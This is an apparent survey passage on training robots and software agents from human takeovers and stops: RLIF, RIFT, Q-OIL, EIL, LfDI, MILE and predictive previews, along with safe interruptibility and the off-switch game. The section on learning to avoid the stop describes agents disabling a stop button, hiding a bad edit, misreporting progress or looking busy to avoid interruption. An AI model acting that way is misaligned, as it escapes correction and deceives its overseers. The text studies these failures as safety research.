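The distributions that policies can produce form a many-sided solid, and those with the fewest stops form one of its faces. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, this face is a single point, and avoiding stops solves the task. If the supervisor stops only one dangerous action, the face is large and contains many useless policies. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the stops are by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies on the face.

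Their name for the problem of learning from stops of any informativeness is robust intervention learning. Their solution, RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning), relies on a prior policy $\pi_0$, usually one cloned from demonstrations, to choose among the policies that avoid stops. It maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, \mathrm{KL}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big]$$

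The KL term grows as the new policy departs from the prior, and $\omega$ sets how much that costs. The procedure is:

1. Start with the prior policy.
2. Run the current policy until the task ends or the supervisor presses the stop.
3. Give the stopped step a reward of −1 and all other steps 0.
4. Update the policy with residual Q-learning, which adds a new reward to whatever reward the prior policy implicitly pursues.
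5. Repeat until the policy performs well enough.

In theory, the resulting policy never triggers more stops than the prior did, and it triggers fewer unless the prior already triggered as few as possible. As $\omega$ approaches zero, the method in effect chooses, among the policies that avoid stops, one whose actions are likely under the prior. In the same limit, RLIF chooses one that acts as randomly as possible.

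In the lander experiments, RIFT learned to land even when the supervisor stopped the craft late. When the supervisor pressed the button a fixed number of steps after the triggering action, RIFT succeeded at least 99% of the time at every delay up to 64 steps, while RLIF fell from 62% with no delay to 1% with a delay of 32 steps. When the supervisor missed 99% of the moments when they should have stopped the craft, RIFT still landed 95% of the time and RLIF 20%. False alarms hurt RIFT more than missed stops did, because each one ends the run and hides what would have happened next. When false alarms would interrupt 99% of successful runs, both methods succeeded roughly 60% of the time.

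The results depend on the information in the prior policy. Pronovost and colleagues trained one only on the stops. It succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT barely improved it, because the prior added no information beyond the stops. They also prove that no fixed rule for choosing among stop-free policies works for every task.

Good performance doesn't always require avoiding stops. In one test, the supervisor's rule would have stopped even the expert. RIFT then found a slower approach that neither the expert nor the prior had used, and it sometimes circled back for a second attempt. However, all the supervisors in these experiments were programs. A person's delay varies, and a person may press the button for reasons that no fixed rule captures.

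### When people step in

The simulated supervisors in RLIF, and by default in RIFT, react to how bad the current action is. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked this assumption against their eight human supervisors, who had all controlled robots remotely before. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled about 40,000 of them. The supervisors tended to react to stalled progress instead of single bad actions, and this held for every participant and task.

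The human corrections were often no better than the robot actions they replaced. According to the reference policy's estimates, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. After an average human correction, the robot was 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as it would have been after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended further from the goal than it started.

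These numbers are a problem for RLIF as well as for HG-DAgger. If the robot's last action before a takeover is about as good as its other actions, it should not get the largest share of the penalty. The stall that led to the takeover began earlier, and RLIF can find it only by comparing many runs.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turn their finding into a model of when people step in. With $V^*(s)$ for the value of a state under the reference policy, the probability of stepping in is

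$$g = \begin{cases} p_{\text{stall}} & \text{if } V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}) < c \\ p_{\text{other}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The best fit to the human data had a window of $k = 9$ steps and a threshold of $c = -0.158$. Because the threshold is negative, the fitted model responds to a clear loss of progress over nine steps but not to a plateau.

On held-out data, the model predicted 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a model based on bad actions. Only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted took place, which is higher than the bad-action model's 11.4% and random guessing's 8.4% but leaves most of the timing unexplained. The participants' task was to step in when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If their briefing used those words, some of the pattern comes from it.

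The model was better at predicting which training methods work with people. Four participants supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and the model ranked the methods in the same order as these human tests.

### Rewarding the human's steps

Q-OIL, the training method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on these findings, gives a small bonus $b$ for each step that the person controls, on top of the ordinary task reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They reason that corrections are too poor to copy faithfully but still tend to lead somewhere useful, so the robot should explore in that direction.

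A naive version of this would teach the robot to get stuck and wait for help. Suppose $b = 0.025$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the person controls the robot for 20 steps. Discounted to the moment of the takeover, the bonuses add up to about 0.45. An algorithm with a single value estimate would pass this amount back to the robot's last action before the takeover, so getting stuck would be worth almost half as much as finishing the task.

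Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which are networks that estimate $Q$. The task critic never sees the bonus. The optimistic critic does, but it takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \approx r + b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{human in control}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the robot's own policy would choose there. The bonus raises the estimate only for the human's steps. The policy learns to choose actions that score well with the optimistic critic, and a small cloning term also pulls it towards the human's actions. As the robot improves and people step in less, the bonus automatically becomes rarer in the data.

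On simulated tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic, success fell as the bonus grew. On a small grid, the single critic spread the bonus over every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck on its way to the goal.

RLIF penalises the robot's step before a takeover, while Q-OIL rewards the human's steps after it. Both therefore favour the human's part of the run over the robot's. Q-OIL leaves any penalty for the takeover to the task reward, so unlike RLIF, it needs a way to detect success.

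Four human participants supervised simulated robots in a total of 48 runs. Q-OIL did best and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger learned something, but RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the budget of 8,000 or 12,000 steps. RLIF did succeed at inserting a peg, a different task supervised by an expert operator, so it may depend heavily on who supervises it and how.

On a real arm, with one person supervising three tasks, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and it took almost 30% less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used it to improve a pretrained VLA that controls two arms. The improved VLA put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials, while a mix of cloning and reinforcement learning never succeeded. On a pouring task, it succeeded in 70% of 10 trials, compared with 30% for the other method. Training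 on the backpack task involved 17 human takeovers, compared with 36 for the other method. The evidence is consistent across settings, though very few people took part in the real-robot experiments. HG-DAgger was competitive when the simulated corrections were perfect, so Q-OIL's advantage depends on corrections being as flawed as those in the study.

### Learning to avoid the stop

Penalising takeovers could teach the agent to avoid being stopped instead of avoiding errors. The lander that stays off the ground is a mild case. A worse case would be an agent that could disable the stop button, because under the RLIF reward it would then receive 0 on every step, the best possible score. The robots in these studies could not do this, but a software agent could hide a bad edit or report progress it had not made. Agents trained on user feedback in deployed products can game that feedback in similar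 ways. If people mainly take over when an agent stalls, it could also reduce takeovers by looking busy.

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions even when they carry no penalty. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

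Pronovost and colleagues ran into a similar effect by accident. Their software treated a stop as the true end of the task, which cut off all the reward the agent still expected to collect. The lander therefore learned to avoid stops even with the penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by keeping the value of the next state in the calculation, as though the run had continued. If $e$ is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the target for the value estimate changes from $-e$ to $-e + \gamma V(s')$.

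Orseau and Armstrong want interruptions to leave no trace in what the agent learns. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. With $I(s)$ for whether state $s$ calls for an interruption, $\theta_t$ for the probability that it then takes effect, and $\pi_{\text{INT}}$ for the policy imposed on the agent, the behaviour becomes

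$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1-\theta_t I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Teegavarapu and colleagues use a mixture of the same form for human takeovers. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy $\pi$ converges, despite the interruptions, to the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether that happens depends on the learning algorithm. Two classic algorithms differ only in how they estimate the future:

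$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning updates its values using the best action in the next state, whatever the agent then does. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, which may be one that the interruption forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong construct a case with $\gamma = 0.5$ in which a safe option gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, for a total value of 1.8. The other option gives 1 at every step, which would total 2 without interruptions, but it leads to a state where a person interrupts at least half the time and the agent earns nothing for that step. The interruptions reduce its value to at most 1.75. Sarsa learns to take the safe option, while Q-learning learns that the other one is better. A small change makes Sarsa safe to interrupt too, by drawing the next action for the update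 from the agent's own policy and ignoring the forced one. Q-OIL's task critic does much the same when it uses the robot's own choice of next action.

The proofs require a finite number of states and continued exploration, so the chance that an interruption takes effect can approach certainty only slowly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without estimating values, can have this property.

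Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee doesn't apply to an agent trained with RLIF. The forced action doesn't affect what Q-learning learns, but a penalty in the reward does, so the agent will learn to avoid a stop that carries a reward of −1. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward and that interruptions only distort it, whereas Luo and colleagues have no task reward and rely on the interruptions to provide one.

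Each assumption fits some interruptions. The warehouse robot made no mistake when it went out in the rain, so it should learn nothing from being carried in. The coding agent was wrong to edit the live server's configuration, and ignoring the interruption would discard the only evidence of that mistake. Developers can't tell the two cases apart from a log that records a stop without its reason.

Safe interruptibility also works only if the agent doesn't model interruptions as part of its environment. An agent that can model the person who can interrupt it could predict an interruption it has never experienced and plan around it.

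### A stop as evidence

Another answer to the objection is to change what a stop means to the agent. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot that wants what the person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is $U_a$. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) formalises this as a game of incomplete information, because the person knows $U_a$ and the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

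If the person allows the action with probability $\pi^H(U_a)$, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a], 0\}$$

Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that its action is worth 4 and a 30% chance that it is worth −6. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 2.8 on average. The robot would therefore lose 1.8 on average by disabling the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether its action is good or bad.

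Both conditions matter. If the person in this example decides wrongly with probability $q$, waiting is worth $2.8 - 4.6q$, and the robot does better by acting at once when $q$ exceeds about 39%. A robot that is certain its action is good loses by waiting if the person makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that acting without waiting is sometimes right. For example, an autonomous car should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the same problem with people whose rationality is limited.

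The game describes an agent that already aims at the person's interests, and penalising stops doesn't produce such an agent. But the game does suggest treating a stop in training as evidence that some earlier action was bad. The agent would then gain nothing by hiding that action, because the action would still be bad. RLIF instead penalises the stop itself, so the agent gains as much by preventing the stop as by avoiding the mistake.

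In the game, though, the person judges an announced action before it happens. Without the typed explanation, the stop in the configuration-file run would mostly have been evidence about the debugging, not the bad edit.

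## Working back from the takeover to where the error began

How far back an error lies depends largely on how closely the person was watching. Suppose that an agent makes its first error with probability $h$ at each step. From the next step on, the person notices with probability $q$ per step and takes over as soon as they do. For a takeover at step $t$ to have a lag of $L$, the run must contain $t-L-1$ sound steps, then the error, then $L-1$ steps on which the person notices nothing, and finally the step on which they notice. The probability of that sequence is

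$$(1-h)^{t-L-1}\,h\,(1-q)^{L-1}\,q \;\propto\; \left(\frac{1-q}{1-h}\right)^{L}$$

Each extra step of lag therefore multiplies the probability by the same ratio, $r = (1-q)/(1-h)$. In a long run, the lag is at most $n$ steps with probability $1-r^n$. With $h = 0.02$, this gives:

| Chance of noticing, per step | Half the probability lies within | 90% lies within | Chance that the last 15 steps include the onset |
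|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 steps | 7 steps | 99% |
| 0.10 | 9 steps | 28 steps | 72% |
| 0.05 | 23 steps | 75 steps | 37% |

The chance of noticing is one sixth as high in the last row as in the first, but the stretch of steps that holds 90% of the probability is more than ten times longer. If $q$ fell to 0.02, the same as $h$, every earlier step would be equally likely to be the onset.

In the example of the wrong configuration file, the user interrupted at step 31, 19 steps after the bad edit at step 12. If the user notices errors with probability 0.3 per step, the probability of a lag at least that long is about 0.2%. If the user notices with probability 0.05, it is 29%, given that the run had only 30 earlier steps. For this less attentive user, the most likely single step for the error is still step 30, the last one before the interruption, but its probability is only 5%, against 3%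 for step 12, so timing alone hardly separates the two.

A fixed penalty window does badly here. The 15-step window that Sirius uses misses the edit, and a 19-step window includes it but also penalizes 18 harmless steps. With the inattentive user, the window would have to cover 26 of the 30 steps to have a 90% chance of including the onset. A fixed window does less harm in driving, where the steps between onset and takeover are often bad too, because the car drifts further off the road with each one.

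The calculation also treats $q$ as constant, which it rarely is. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in once progress has stalled, so an error that doesn't slow the agent down can stay hidden for a long time. Some people also wait on purpose. A participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds before intervening when a robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. When people wait like this, the steps just before the takeover become the least likely place for the error to have begun instead of the most likely.

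### Expert Intervention Learning

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the method of Spencer and colleagues, uses a fixed window. Its model of the supervisor, which Spencer and colleagues set out in 2020, is simple. The person regards some combinations of state and action as good enough. They leave the robot alone while it stays among these, and take over as soon as it leaves them. The method then works as follows:

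1. Run the current policy while the person watches.
2. If they take over, label the robot's last few steps before the takeover as bad and all its earlier steps as good enough.
3. Label the person's own steps as actions to imitate.
4. Fit a cost function $Q_\theta(s,a)$ to all the labels collected so far.
5. Let the new policy choose the action with the lowest cost in each state, and repeat.

With $B$ for the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable cost, and $a_h$ for the person's action, the three labels lead to three losses:

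$$\ell_{\text{good}} = \max(0,\, Q_\theta(s,a) - B)$$

$$\ell_{\text{bad}} = \max(0,\, B - Q_\theta(s,a))$$

$$\ell_{\text{human}} = \sum_{a'} \max(0,\, Q_\theta(s,a_h) - Q_\theta(s,a'))$$

The first loss is zero for any cost below the threshold, so another action in the same state can still have a lower cost than the one the person tolerated. The third loss requires the person's action to have a lower cost than every alternative.

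The first two losses let the robot learn to avoid bad states, which HG-DAgger does not teach. Spencer and colleagues prove the difference with a toy problem. At the first junction, the robot can turn right, which is safe, or left, which leads to a second junction where the person always takes over and turns left. A policy that turns left at both junctions copies the person perfectly, so HG-DAgger does not correct it, even though it triggers a takeover on every run. EIL penalises the policy for reaching the second junction.

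In experiments with a one-tenth-scale car, Spencer and colleagues labelled the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, which is about 3 metres of driving. They chose 15 to match how many steps ahead the car's planner looks, because the driver's reaction time was usually much shorter. On the real car, the extra labels made driving smoother but did not speed up learning. EIL needed 1,120 steps to stop colliding on a sharp right turn, 311 of them under human control, while HG-DAgger needed 560, with 223 under human control. However, HG-DAgger's final policy weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217 compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver.

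The human supervisor in that experiment had instructions to step in as consistently as possible. When Spencer and colleagues replaced the supervisor with a program that gave very different scores to similar-looking scenes in a racing game, both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. The labels contradicted each other, with some bad states marked good and some good states marked bad.

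A supervisor who intervenes late causes the same kind of mislabelling, but systematically. In the coding run, the edit at step 12 lies outside the 15-step window, so EIL would train its cost estimate to stay low for the one action that caused the trouble.

### Learning from delayed interventions

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured how much late intervention reduces performance. They trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid robot, using three equally large sets of corrections that differed in how late the supervisor stepped in. The supervisor was a program that compared the robot's actions with those of an expert policy, so its delay was easy to control. Late corrections show more of how to recover from errors and less of how to avoid them. The average reward was 4,165 with a low delay, 3,714 with a medium delay and 3,343 with a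 high delay. Runs also ended early about three times as often with the high delay as with the low one.

This is compatible with a simulation by Spencer and colleagues, in which a supervisor who stepped in very readily trained a worse driving policy than a more tolerant one. The eager supervisor stopped the car before it could make instructive mistakes, whereas even the least delayed supervisor in the humanoid experiment waited for some error to build up. Some delay therefore helps, but if the supervisor waits too long, the policy has only emergencies to learn from.

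Zhu and colleagues propose a method called Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI). They suppose that the supervisor keeps a running total of how bad the last $w$ steps have been, according to a private cost function $c^*$, and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

If a drifting car adds 0.2 to the total at every step, a driver with a tolerance of 1 takes over on the sixth step of the drift, and a driver with a tolerance of 3 takes over on the sixteenth. A serious mistake can exceed either tolerance in a single step. A distracted driver, or one who trusts the car to correct itself, has a higher tolerance.

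The training procedure can't observe $\alpha$, so the supervisor rates each takeover afterwards on a scale of four:

1. The agent had made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
2. It had made a significant mistake that would have led to a crash within 10 steps, had slowed down a lot, or had missed a clear opportunity.
3. It was in a critical state, and only immediate action could save the run.
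4. It had already crashed, or the supervisor took over too late to prevent it.

Zhu and colleagues chose coarse ratings because people are poor at giving exact numbers. The supervisor can also give the ratings after all the runs are over.

The ratings make it possible to compare stretches of different runs. Suppose stretch $A$ ended in a takeover at tolerance 3, and stretch $B$ passed without one under a supervisor with tolerance 2. The cost of $A$ was then above 3 and the cost of $B$ was at most 2, so $A$ was worse. If the tolerance for $B$ had been 4, nothing would follow, because a very tolerant supervisor might have let a worse stretch pass. LfDI trains a cost function $c$ on the valid comparisons. With $C(A)$ for the sum of $c$ over the steps of $A$, the modelled probability that $A$ was worse is

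$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{C(A)}}{e^{C(A)}+e^{C(B)}}$$

No individual step is labeled as bad in this procedure, so blame has to come from comparing stretches that end in a takeover with stretches that don't. A type of action found mainly before takeovers should get more blame, while one that is equally common in both should get little, because it can't explain the difference between them. RLIF relies on the same comparison between runs, but LfDI also accounts for how patient the supervisor was.

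The comparisons leave the scale of the costs poorly defined, so a second loss fixes it with the person's own actions. The procedure adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an expert action $a^*$ and trains the cost function to return the size of the noise:

$$L_{\text{expert}} = (c(s, a^*+\epsilon) - \|\epsilon\|)^2$$

The final policy then has to keep the estimated cost low in every state and to copy the person in the states where they were in control. Leaving out a standard penalty on large network weights, its loss is

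$$L_\pi = c(s,\pi(s))^2 + \|\pi(s)-a^*\|^2$$

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human supervisors on a simulated four-lane highway and collected over 2,200 interventions. A run ended early if the car crashed or left the road.

| Method | Distance travelled | Runs ended early |
|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% |
| LfDI with imprecise ratings | 706 | 58% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% |

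The imprecise ratings replaced the supervisor's own judgement of each takeover with the tolerance the supervisor had been asked beforehand to aim for. This reduced the distance by about a quarter, so LfDI depends on people being able to say how late they were. Even with the imprecise ratings, LfDI did better than the methods without ratings.

The EIL result also shows the limits of a fixed window. Zhu and colleagues first labelled all 30 steps before a takeover as bad, which performed poorly, presumably because many of those steps were fine. They settled on labelling only steps more than 30 before the takeover as good enough, but every EIL run still ended early.

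LfDI's advantage depends on both the segment comparisons and the loss on noisy expert actions. With either one removed, the car covered only 381 units. The gains were smaller on other tasks. At a roundabout, LfDI completed 72% of runs, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger. At an intersection the two were about equal, although LfDI crashed somewhat less. On the humanoid with high delay, LfDI reached a reward of 3,863, recovering about three fifths of the reward HG-DAgger had lost to the delay. A method that learned from extra segment comparisons without modelling delay reached 3,739 there, so much of the recovery may come from having any learned cost function.

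The four ratings measure how serious the situation had become, not how long ago it started. A car drifting towards a tree is in more danger the longer it drifts, but a software agent's error can be equally serious whether it is recent or old. The user who finds the wrong file edited might rate the takeover 4 because the live server has already changed, whether the edit happened one step ago or nineteen. LfDI also ignores any error outside its window of $w$ steps.

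### Modelling the decision to step in

The meaning of a supervisor's silence also depends on how much effort it takes to intervene. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) includes this in its model of the supervisor. In its example, a robot arm moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. A person is likely to step in if the jar is glass, but less likely if it is plastic, because a mistake would matter less.

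In the model, the person doesn't see the robot's next action before it happens. They have an expectation of it, $\hat\pi$, based on what they have seen the robot do. They compare the value of their own preferred action $a_h$ with the value they expect from the robot, and step in if the difference is large enough to justify the effort $c$:

$$P(\text{step in} \mid s, a_h) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)$$

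The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the robot's next action will be 3 units worse than the person's would be, and a 90% chance that it will be equally good. If intervening takes 1 unit of effort, the person would not intervene in the bad case only about 2% of the time, so seeing no intervention lowers the probability of the bad case from 10% to 0.3%. If intervening takes 3 units, they would not intervene in the bad case half the time, and seeing no intervention lowers the probability only to about 5%. A supervisor's inaction is therefore much more informative when they have a hand on the controls than when they would have to cross the room.

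The robot doesn't know $Q$. Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid this problem by assuming that better actions are exponentially more likely under the person's policy $\pi_h$. Differences in value then equal differences in log-probability:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s)$$

Two networks learn together, one for the policy and one for the person's expectation of the robot. Half of the training loss trains them to predict when the person intervened, and the other half trains the policy to copy what the person did. Steps without an intervention also change the policy, because it has to help predict that the person wouldn't intervene, but it doesn't have to copy the robot's actions at those steps.

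MILE reached 80% success at fitting an eight-sided block through a matching hole with a real robot arm after four rounds of three runs each, while HG-DAgger and the other imitation methods barely improved. In a study with 10 participants, it was better at predicting when people would step in than a neural network trained directly on earlier interventions. MILE also did best or tied for best in the simulations, but this is weaker evidence because the simulated supervisors stepped in according to MILE's own model.

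MILE models a person's reaction to the current state only. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that this leaves out someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers. The model also assumes that the person's expectation of the robot is accurate. A supervisor who wrongly trusts the robot will stay silent before a mistake, and MILE will treat that silence as mild approval.

### Timing as a clue to the goal

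The timing of a takeover can also help identify what the person wanted, even when it doesn't locate the error. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people. Each person watched a robot arm insert shapes into holes of matching colour, and could grab the arm and move it at any time. Unknown to them, the robot was following fixed paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one.

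In those runs the plan contained the error from the first step. The person could react only once the movement made it visible, so part of the lag came from the task. For an equally attentive supervisor, the lag would be longer with two holes close together than with two far apart.

Wang and colleagues first trained a model to predict when a correction would come, based on seven features of the robot's motion. It did better than the same kind of model using only the path's efficiency. Removing the robot's distance from its goal improved most predictions, so people seem to respond more to how the arm moves than to how far it has left to go. Wang and colleagues conclude that the decision to step in depends on the history of the movement and not only on its current state. That is plausible, but both models received the history, so the comparison mainly supports using several features.

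They then used the timing to infer the intended hole. If $g$ is a possible goal, $t_c$ the time of the correction and $s_c$ its location and direction, the combined estimate is

$$P(g \mid t_c, s_c) \propto P(t_c \mid g)^{0.8}\,P(s_c \mid g)^{0.2}$$

When the robot had data only on where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed it, adding the timing improved its estimate of the goal. This held for corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the planned movement. When the data also included the latest corrections, adding the timing made the estimate worse than using location alone, because people often grabbed the arm when it was already close to the right hole.

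The timing didn't help either once the robot knew where the person had let go of the arm, because people usually released it almost exactly at the goal. Wang and colleagues expect timing to matter more in tasks where the end of a correction reveals less. The extreme case is when the person only stops the robot, because they supply no movement to learn from.

### Stepping in before the error

Another approach shortens the lag by showing the person what the agent is about to do. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show the supervisor of a simulated car a forecast of its next 10 steps, or one second of driving. If the forecast ends in a crash, the person takes over before the crash can happen.

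This creates a new gap in the data. The person's corrections now come from states that are still safe, and the policy also has to behave well in the dangerous states that the takeover prevented. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) fills the gap by carrying the correction forward. At the moment of the takeover, the robot proposed action $a_n$ and the person chose $a_h$. PPL assumes that the person would make the same choice in each of the first $L$ predicted states $\tilde s_1, \dots, \tilde s_L$ (here $L$ counts steps forward). It adds this loss to ordinary cloning of the person's actions:

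$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s_i) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde s_i)\big)\big]$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss separates the two actions. The loss is small when the policy gives the person's action a much higher probability than the robot's.

The assumption becomes less reliable further ahead. If a driver swerves left around a parked car, swerving left is also right one or two steps later, but ten steps later it might take the car off the road. Looking further ahead covers more of the states the policy would visit, but makes the assumed preferences less accurate. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the person's performance and the policy's that includes both effects. In the driving task, success was highest at $L = 4$ and fell with much longer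 horizons.

With a real human supervisor and 10,000 steps of training, PPL succeeded on 76% of test drives. The best other method reached 46%, while IWR reached 23% and EIL 1%. The supervisor controlled the car for 29% of the steps under PPL and 69% under EIL. In a separate test with a simulated supervisor, the success rate fell from 81% to 42% when Cai and colleagues removed the preferences but kept the cloning, so the forecast display alone doesn't explain the result. They assume the supervisor always knows and performs the best action.

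*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2026) applied the idea to a real robot arm. The operator wears a headset that overlays the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds on the workspace. After a takeover, the policy keeps planning without moving the arm, and the operator still sees its plans. The system pairs each plan the operator doesn't accept with the movement the arm then made from the same position, so unlike PPL, it doesn't have to estimate what the person would have done in a state that never occurred. The operator hands back control when a plan looks acceptable, and the system doesn't count that plan as rejected.

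Compared with HG-DAgger, the method raised average success on four tasks from 44.0% to 70.3% with one type of policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% with a pretrained VLA. Each condition used only five runs with corrections. Policies trained on early corrections also made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as those trained on late ones. The comparison with HG-DAgger combines the preview with a different training objective, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from earlier takeovers alone. The method also counts every plan during a takeover as rejected until the operator returns control, even if they kept it for convenience.

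In both systems the person rejects a plan they can see, so the training procedure doesn't have to search earlier steps for the error. Drivers' corrections of self-driving cars also raise the problem of finding where the error began, and developers there can instead shift the labels to an earlier moment. A preview helps only with errors that appear within the period it covers, so a one-second forecast doesn't show that the car should have taken another road. A preview of the coding agent's edit at step 12 would have come at the right time, but the user would still have had to notice that the file belonged to the live server.

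### What the moment of takeover identifies

Without a preview, a takeover usually means that an error began no later than the step before. If the person took over because they anticipated an error, the run may contain no mistake yet. How much earlier an error could have begun depends on how likely the person was to notice it, which varies from person to person.

The error can begin even before the agent does anything a supervisor would object to. Pronovost and colleagues point out that an action that never triggers a takeover may still lead to states where one is unavoidable. Entering a bend slightly too fast can have this effect. A training procedure that looks only for the first visibly bad step would place the start of such an error too late.

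Researchers who study failed runs of software agents have a precise definition of what they are looking for. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure:

$$t_{\text{err}} = \min\{t : a_t \text{ is incorrect and contributed to the failure}\}$$

Finding where an error began is slow by hand. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), runs can contain hundreds of steps, and labels for single steps are costly and often ambiguous because judging a step may take expert knowledge.

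A stated reason can narrow the search far more than timing does. In the configuration example, the user's mention of the wrong file raises the probability that the error began at step 12 from 3% to near certainty, provided the agent edited that file only once. If it had done so at steps 12 and 20, step 20 would be only slightly more likely under the timing model for the inattentive user, at 56% to 44%, so nearly all the useful information would still come from the user's words. Gao and colleagues recommend that robot logs record what triggered each takeover, which would serve a similar purpose. However, a user may name only a symptom. "The timeout hasn't changed" would have been true at step 31, but it would not have identified the live server's file.

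When nobody gives a reason for a takeover, a replay can test a suspect step. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that returns to a step of a software agent's run, lets the agent choose again under the same policy, and measures how the outcomes change. Suppose eight out of ten replays from just before step 12 succeed, but none of ten from just after it do. The edit at step 12 is then very likely what ruined the run. The drop matters more than the success rate, because a replay from step 5 would also give the agent another chance to choose the right file at step 12, so its success wouldn't show that step 5 was wrong. The tool has a rule for handling this problem, and its developer tested the rule on artificial runs with known errors.

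If the success rate drops only once, repeatedly halving the range would find where it drops among 30 steps with about five restart points. Each point needs several replays, and the environment has to return to its earlier state before each one. This is easy in a simulator. *RoboRecover* (2026), a test of how well robot policies recover, restarts simulated robots 30 steps earlier to give them a smaller deviation to correct. Restoring an earlier state is much harder on a live server or after coffee has spilled.

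Some failures have no single onset. A car can drift off the road through thirty small steering errors, none of which would have mattered alone. In other cases, several steps depend on one another. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), a group of agents fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, compares two of the rankings at step 16 and reports the resulting count at step 19. For each suspect step, DeFA has a language model judge whether a correct alternative was available and whether it would have saved the run. If several steps pass this test, the model chooses the one that explains the failure most directly. Here it chose step 16, which matched the human annotation. In a closer case, the answer would depend as much on the rule for choosing as on what happened in the run.

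An underspecified request is harder still. Suppose the user had asked for a longer timeout on "the server" without saying which one. In replays from the start, the agent would sometimes edit the live server's file and sometimes the test server's, and the success rate would still drop at step 12. The drop would show where the outcome was settled, but the edit there would have been a reasonable reading of the request rather than a clear mistake. Penalising it could teach the agent to prefer test servers, which would be wrong for the next user who means the live one. A better training example might be for the agent to ask at step 1 which server the user meant, but neither the interruption nor the correction contains that question.

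## Disengagement and takeover data from self-driving cars

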